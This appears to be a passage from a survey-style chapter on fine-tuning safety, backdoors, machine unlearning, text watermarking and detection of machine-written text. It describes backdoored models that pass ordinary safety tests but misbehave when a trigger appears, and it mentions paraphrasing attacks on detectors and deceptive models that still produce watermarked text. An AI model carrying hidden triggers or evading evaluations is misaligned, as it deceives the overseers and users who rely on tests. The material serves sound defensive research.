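The training data still affect how much damage fine-tuning does. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, kept the questions in Dolly and Alpaca but replaced the answers with ones written by the model itself. Training on these did far less damage than training on the original answers with the same settings. The original answers presumably required larger changes to the parameters because they were less like what the model would have written.

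The direction of those changes may matter as well as their size. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) describes harmless fine-tuning as a gradual drift in dangerous directions, with some examples contributing more than others. It proposes scoring each example by its contribution, which could let developers find risky examples that contain nothing harmful.

### Is there a free lunch?

Chen takes the less hopeful view in a July 2025 talk, *There's No Free Lunch in Safety in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*. According to the abstract, Chen explains the causes of "fundamental trade-offs between safety and capability". In a related theoretical paper, *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025), Chen, Shen and colleagues say that improving a model's capability through fine-tuning "inevitably compromises safety".

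Kim and colleagues say nearly the opposite. In their view, poor training choices, "rather than inherent trade-offs", often cause the problem. If they are right, a developer may often be able to avoid most of the damage from fine-tuning, whereas if a trade-off is inevitable, better settings can only reduce that damage.

A weaker version of Chen's claim is compatible with their results. There may be a limit to how safe and capable a fine-tuned model can be at once, while ordinary training falls well short of it. Averaging reduced unsafe answers after training on Alpaca from 18.5% to 3.1% and raised the MT-Bench score from 4.98 to 5.38. Safe LoRA also improved both safety and helpfulness on the same dataset. Neither improvement would have been possible if the ordinary fine-tuned model had already been at the limit. "Inevitably" therefore seems too strong for what developers usually see, though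 these experiments can't rule out a limit beyond the levels they reached.

The measurements are also noisy. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on Dolly and Alpaca, repeating each run five times with different random seeds, which determine chance elements such as the order of the examples. They tested the models on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a version of Llama 3.2 fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another, despite identical data and settings.

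That gap of nine percentage points is almost as large as the improvement Kim and colleagues got from better settings on Alpaca. The models and tests differ, so the comparison is rough, but a single run is weak evidence that one defence beats another by a few points. Both models that Fraser and colleagues tested became more harmful in every case after fine-tuning on the original versions of Dolly and Alpaca, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. However, they describe the models as instruction-tuned but link to the versions without that training, which may have had little safety alignment to lose.

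*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), which retests Safe LoRA, reports that conclusions about fine-tuning can depend on the safety benchmark and the evaluator that judges the answers.

Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's own service, and its answers became safer. They suspect that OpenAI had added protections during or after fine-tuning. Such protections would benefit customers, but the results of experiments on closed models may then reflect the provider's precautions more than the effects of fine-tuning.

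### Backdoors

A model whose refusals have weakened will usually fail an ordinary safety test, but the same test can miss a backdoor, because a backdoor takes effect only when a chosen trigger is present. Qi and colleagues demonstrated this with GPT-3.5 Turbo. A version with a backdoor had a harmfulness rate of 4.2% on their usual test, not far above the original model's 1.8%, but a rate of 63.3% when the trigger was present.

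Chapter 17 covers backdoors in diffusion models, which turn random noise into images. In *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (2023), Chou, Chen and Ho showed that a compromised model could make normal images from ordinary inputs but produce an image chosen by the attacker when it received a trigger. The attacker could add the backdoor by fine-tuning an existing model instead of training one from scratch. The follow-up, *VillanDiffusion* (2023), extended the work to more kinds of diffusion model, including those that take text prompts.

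This is mainly a supply-chain problem. Many people download image generators that strangers have fine-tuned, and they can't tell from sample images whether a model has a backdoor. Someone who builds a product on the model inherits the backdoor, and anyone who trains another system on its images may inherit it too.

*Elijah* (2024), which Chen co-wrote, tested a backdoor detection and removal method on hundreds of diffusion models. It reported detecting close to 100% of the backdoors and nearly eliminating their effects without much loss of image quality, but it tested the method against only three existing attacks.

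The 2025 benchmark *BackdoorDM* covers nine attack methods and four defences, and distinguishes three types of attack and five types of target. A backdoor might produce one fixed image, for example, or change only an object or the style. This variety makes detection harder. A defence that looks for suspicious patterns in the starting noise would not be expected to detect a trigger in a text prompt, and one that looks for the same image appearing repeatedly may miss a subtle change of style. A clean result from such a defence is evidence against the kinds of backdoor it was built to find, but provides little evidence about others.

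### Removing what a model has learned

When developers want a model to unlearn particular data, the model should ideally behave afterward as if it had never seen them. Retraining without the data would achieve this directly but is usually far too expensive for a large language model.

Liu co-wrote *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024), which reviews the subject. A common way to write the objective is:

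minimise L_forget(θ) + λL_retain(θ)

Suppose a model has memorised a private person's phone number. The forget loss, L_forget, is high while the model still outputs the number and falls as it stops. The retain loss, L_retain, measures the model's errors on information it should keep, such as how to format a phone number or which number to call in an emergency. Without the retain loss, a model could minimise the forget loss by forgetting everything.

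The weight λ sets how much keeping the model's other knowledge counts in the total loss. Suppose one version of the model has a forget loss of 0.1 and a retain loss of 0.9, and another has losses of 0.4 and 0.2. With λ = 0.1, the totals are 0.19 and 0.42, so the first version scores better even though it has lost a lot of useful knowledge. With λ = 1, the totals are 1.0 and 0.6, so the second scores better even though it is more likely to reveal the number.

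The forget loss also depends on what the model should do instead of giving the original answer. In targeted unlearning, developers train it to give a chosen reply, such as "I don't know". In untargeted unlearning, they only make the original answer less likely. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) finds that a model behaves unpredictably after untargeted unlearning and may make up answers. It also finds that the usual safeguards for other knowledge are too weak in targeted unlearning, so a model may start saying "I don't know" to questions it should answer. For untargeted unlearning, the paper proposes training the model towards maximum uncertainty about the forgotten answer. For targeted unlearning, it proposes adding a loss that preserves the model's other answers.

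A model that answers "I don't know" when asked for someone's phone number may still have the number in its parameters. That is fine if a company only wants its chatbot to stop giving the number out, but not if the person has a right to have the data deleted, or if the knowledge is dangerous and anyone can download the model. Repeating the original question can't show whether the information is gone or the model is only refusing to give it. Testers have to rephrase the question, ask for the information indirectly, and try to recover it through further training. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* lists such adversarial testing among the subjects that earlier work had overlooked, along with defining exactly what the model should forget.

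Compressing a model can bring back knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) tested compression that stores a model's parameters less precisely, which people often use to save memory. Before compression, models unlearned with methods designed to preserve their usefulness retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. After compression to four bits per parameter, they retained 83%.

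The likely reason is that these methods change the parameters only slightly. If unlearning changes a parameter from 0.52 to 0.54 and compression then rounds it to the nearest tenth, the result is 0.5, the same as without unlearning. Small changes help preserve refusals during fine-tuning, but they also make unlearning easier to undo.

Further training can also restore removed knowledge, even when the new data are harmless. Researchers call this benign relearning, and the survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) cites work that attributes it partly to similar sentence structure. Refusals also seem to persist after they appear lost. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour to less influential parts of a model without erasing it. This persistence makes refusals easier to restore, but it is a serious problem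 for anyone trying to delete dangerous knowledge.

*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the field as in its early stages, with basic problems in defining and evaluating success. Those problems matter especially for the uses suggested by the title of Liu's 2026 volume, *Machine Unlearning for Governance of Foundation Models*. A regulator, or a person who has asked a company to delete their data, needs evidence that the data are gone, and a chatbot's refusal to reveal them doesn't provide it. Agents make deletion harder because they may keep notes outside the model. A company could remove a phone number from the model's parameters, and an agent could still look it up in its notes.

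## Identifying machine-written text

Chapters 15 and 16 of *Introduction to Foundation Models* cover how to tell that a machine wrote a text. Each chapter covers one of the two main methods, watermarking and detection. The model's operator adds a watermark while the model is generating the text. A detector judges text without a watermark, using only the writing itself.

An operator who adds a watermark knows what pattern to look for and can calculate how often human text would show it by chance. But watermarking only works if the model's owner cooperates, as lecture notes from MIT (2026) point out. Anyone can run a detector on any text, but its error rates are known only from testing, and they may change with the kind of writing or when a new model comes out.

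### The green-list watermark

Language models write one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws one token at random. The standard watermark, which Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed, changes the scores just before the draw:

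1. Turn the previous token into a number with a hash function, and use that number to start a random number generator.
2. Use the generator to split the vocabulary into a green list, which contains a share γ of the tokens, and a red list with the rest.
3. Add a constant, δ, to the score of every green token.
4. Convert the new scores into probabilities and draw a token as usual.

The lists depend on the previous token, so a reader won't see the same words favoured throughout the text. A tester who knows the hash function and the random number generator can rebuild the green list for each position and count the green tokens without access to the model.

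A writer who knows nothing about the lists will use green tokens at roughly the rate γ. The test measures how far a text departs from that:

z = (G − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens and G is the number from the green list. Chance would give about γT green tokens, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that number. Suppose γ is 0.5 and 130 of a text's 200 tokens are green. Chance would give about 100, with a standard deviation of 7.07, so z = 30 ÷ 7.07 ≈ 4.24. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, which unmarked text should exceed only about three times in 100,000. The tester would therefore conclude that this text has the watermark.

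This is probably the best example of the hypothesis testing that Chen wants safety research to use. Because the operator designs the pattern, the null hypothesis is precise and the false-positive rate can be calculated without relying on another model's judgement.

The arithmetic is valid only if each token is separate evidence. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article that uses the full name 40 times gets 40 green tokens from one coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore suggest counting each repeated phrase only once.

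The watermark was tested on about 500 passages of 200 tokens each from a small language model, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. The passages had an average of 159.5 green tokens, and the test detected the watermark in 98.4% of the passages.

### Why short or predictable text is hard to mark

For a given share of green tokens, z grows with the square root of the text's length. A text that is 65% green has a z of 4.24 at 200 tokens but only 1.34 at 20 tokens, which could easily happen by chance. To reach the threshold, a text needs about 178 tokens if 65% of them are green, and 16 if all of them are.

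Predictable text is hard to watermark because the method works only where several tokens are plausible. Suppose two tokens are equally likely and one is green. With δ = 2, the green token's probability rises from 50% to 88%. But if "Obama" is red and has a 99.9% probability of coming next, its probability falls only to about 99.3%, even if all the alternatives are green. This keeps the model from writing nonsense, but it leaves almost no trace of the watermark. Computer code and familiar quotations contain many such predictable tokens.

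The experiment fits this explanation. The test mostly missed predictable passages, typically ones in which the model was repeating memorised human text. It missed none of the three-quarters of passages where the model had the most freedom. A larger δ would make the mark stronger but push the model towards worse words more often.

### What Duwak adds

*Duwak* (Zhu, Galjaard and colleagues, 2024), which Chen co-wrote, keeps the green list and, instead of strengthening it, adds a second watermark that changes how the model draws tokens. A separate secret key selects about half the positions in the text. At those positions, the model picks, from a few of the most likely tokens, one that is both probable and unlike the recent text. Everywhere else it draws at random as usual.

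A tester with the key checks whether the selected positions are less repetitive than the rest, and compares the result with those from many random keys. Each of the two watermarks then has a p-value, the probability that unmarked text would produce evidence at least as strong. Duwak combines them using a standard formula:

X = −2(ln p₁ + ln p₂)

If the text is unmarked, X follows a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom. Two p-values of 0.05 give X ≈ 12.0 and a combined p-value of about 0.017, which is stronger evidence than either p-value alone.

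Zhu and colleagues measured how many tokens a tester needs to reach a p-value of 0.02. They compared Duwak with the green list alone and with an earlier method of Scott Aaronson's that puts the watermark entirely in the draw. On Llama 2, the results were:

| Watermark | Tokens needed, unedited text | Tokens needed, after paraphrasing by GPT-3.5 | Diversity of wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 113 | 322 | 81.4% |
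| Aaronson's method | 89.5 | 238 | 39.6% |
| Duwak | 94.5 | 193 | 84.0% |

Unmarked text from the same model had a diversity score of 86.7%, so Duwak did little harm to the writing. Duwak's advantage is clearest after paraphrasing. The abstract's figure of "up to 70%" fewer tokens is a best case for edited text. On unedited text, Duwak needed only 16% fewer tokens than the green list.

A p-value of 0.02 is also a lax standard. One unmarked text in 50 would meet it, compared with three in 100,000 for a z above 4. A university that wanted the stricter standard would need longer texts than the table suggests.

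Watermarks in general weaken as people rewrite the text, and someone running a model on their own computer may not use one. Some companies also have reasons not to offer them. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), OpenAI has not released a watermarking tool and says it is wary of stigmatising people who rely on AI to improve their writing, such as non-native English speakers.

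### RADAR: training a detector against a paraphraser

Without a watermark, a tester has to rely on differences between human and machine writing. Early detectors were bad at recognizing these differences. In January 2023 OpenAI released one that, on a set of difficult English texts, caught only 26% of the machine-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written text. OpenAI withdrew the tool that July.

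Paraphrasing was a particular problem, because a detector that recognised a model's usual style often failed once another model had reworded the text. Hu, Chen and Ho (2023), in *RADAR*, dealt with this by training a detector and a paraphraser against each other. The paraphraser rewrites machine text, and its reward is the probability, D, that the detector gives to the rewritten text being human. The detector learns from human text, original machine text and the paraphraser's latest attempts, by minimising the average of:

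L = −log D(human) − λ[log(1 − D(original)) + log(1 − D(paraphrased))]

The loss is low when D is high for human text and low for both kinds of machine text. There are two machine texts for every human one, so Hu and colleagues set λ to 0.5 to balance them. Training continues until the detector stops improving on separate validation data.

They built the training set from 160,000 web documents and had a language model continue the opening of each one to produce the machine text. They repeated this with eight small models, each with 7 billion parameters or fewer: Pythia, Dolly 1.0 and 2.0, Palmyra, Camel, GPT-J, LLaMA and Vicuna. The four test sets were news articles (XSum), reading-comprehension passages (SQuAD), stories (Reddit WritingPrompts) and essays by non-native English speakers (TOEFL).

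The scores below are AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one. Guessing would score 0.5. The paraphraser in the last column is GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had no part in RADAR's training:

| Detector | Original machine text | Paraphrased machine text |
|---|---|---|
| Log rank | 0.904 | 0.426 |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa detector | 0.900 | 0.627 |
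| DetectGPT | 0.867 | 0.434 |
| RADAR | 0.856 | 0.857 |

RADAR did slightly worse than the other detectors on original text but was the only one that paraphrasing did not weaken. Its lowest score against GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.763, was on the essays by non-native speakers, a group that earlier detectors were already biased against. The results are now mainly of historical interest, since both the models and the paraphraser are much less capable than current ones.

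### DivEye: measuring surprise

Basani and Chen (2025), in *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection*, took a different approach with a detector called DivEye. It uses a language model, by default the old and very small GPT-2, to measure how surprising each token is given the ones before it:

S(xₜ) = −log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

DivEye is based on the hypothesis that surprise varies more in human writing, because people mix routine phrases with unexpected ones, while language models consistently produce likely words. It summarises the pattern in nine numbers and gives them to a small classifier. Four describe the overall distribution, including its mean and variance. The other five describe how surprise changes from one token to the next. For example, the sequences 1, 1, 5, 5 and 1, 5, 1, 5 have the same mean and variance, but the second changes more often.

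On RAID, a large benchmark with text from about a dozen models, DivEye detected 93.6% of machine text at a false-positive rate of 5%, while RADAR detected 65.6%. On the broadest test in MAGE, another benchmark, DivEye correctly identified 82.6% of machine text but only 73.7% of human text.

Basani and Chen also present DivEye as a way to improve other detectors. Adding it to RADAR raised average accuracy on the same MAGE test from 61.3% to 80.0%, but DivEye alone scored 78.2%, so RADAR contributed very little. BiScope, another detector, scored 75.1% alone and 84.5% with DivEye, which is better evidence that the methods can complement each other.

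DivEye works less well on very short texts, which have too few tokens to show a pattern. Basani and Chen caution against using it for critical decisions.

### How reliable detectors are now

The best current detectors are much more accurate. Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors, in the versions available in June 2026, on 495 human passages written before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 4%, mostly fiction. All three caught at least 99% of the machine text written from simple prompts.

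The detectors did worse when a model had seen five passages by a particular author and imitated that author's style. Pangram missed 10% of these imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. For scientific writing, each missed about a quarter or more. Zero errors in 495 passages is also compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 0.6%, even if the passages were independent.

General-purpose models can now identify machine-written text too. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) simply asked models whether a person or an AI had written a text. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully machine-written texts, the same as Pangram 4.1. It wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts written by people, while Pangram flagged none. One of the researchers works at Pangram Labs, so the study is not fully independent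 evidence about Pangram.

The leading models were only 77% to 81% accurate at classifying the prose of texts that combined human ideas with AI writing or editing, partly because it is hard to decide what counts as AI prose. Some of the test data apply that label even when a model has changed only about 2% of the words, so a student who used AI just to correct punctuation might reasonably dispute it.

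A detector's low false-positive rate on test data may not hold on other text. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, used a free detector from Pangram, set to flag 1% of human text in a benchmark. It flagged 4.5% of English web pages from before 2022, when almost no one was publishing machine-written text, and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The company's commercial detector flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from the same period, so the problem was with the free detector, not the pages.

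### What a flag means

As with jailbreak filters, the share of flags that are wrong depends on how rare machine-written text is. Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, 50 of which are machine-written, with a detector that catches 90% of machine-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. It will flag 45 machine-written essays and about 10 human-written ones, so roughly one in six flagged students will be innocent.

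The result is very sensitive to the false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate | Machine essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Share of flagged essays that are human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 45 | about 0.1 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 45 | about 10 | 17% |
| 5% | 45 | about 48 | 51% |

At a 5% false positive rate, the rate used in the RAID comparison, most flagged students would be innocent. At the rate Desai and colleagues measured for Gemini, false accusations would be rare, provided the students' essays resembled the test data. If half the essays were machine-written, a 1% rate would make only about 1% of the flags wrong.

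In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it as machine-written. The author denied using AI, and Visokay and colleagues knew of no conclusive finding when they wrote about the case. A flag from a good detector is a reason to investigate, for instance by asking for drafts, but an author has no sure way to prove the flag wrong.

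### Why provenance counts as safety

Knowing where a text came from helps in dealing with people who misuse models. Kirchenbauer and colleagues mention election manipulation, fake news and cheating on coursework as examples of misuse. A platform that can recognise machine-written text can remove a network of fake accounts more easily, and a watermark can help hold a company accountable by showing that its model produced a text. The basic green-list method doesn't identify the customer who requested the text.

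These methods don't test whether the model's own aims are good. A model that deceives its users can still produce perfectly watermarked text, and a student can hand in an essay written by a harmless, obedient model. A text's origin also doesn't settle whether it is true, because people write propaganda too.

Better identification also reduces privacy. Desai and colleagues asked models to name the people who wrote various texts, without giving the models web access or a list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person for 55% of 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, none of which had been public. Its success depended largely on how much of a person's writing was probably in its training data, so people who publish a lot online are the easiest to identify.
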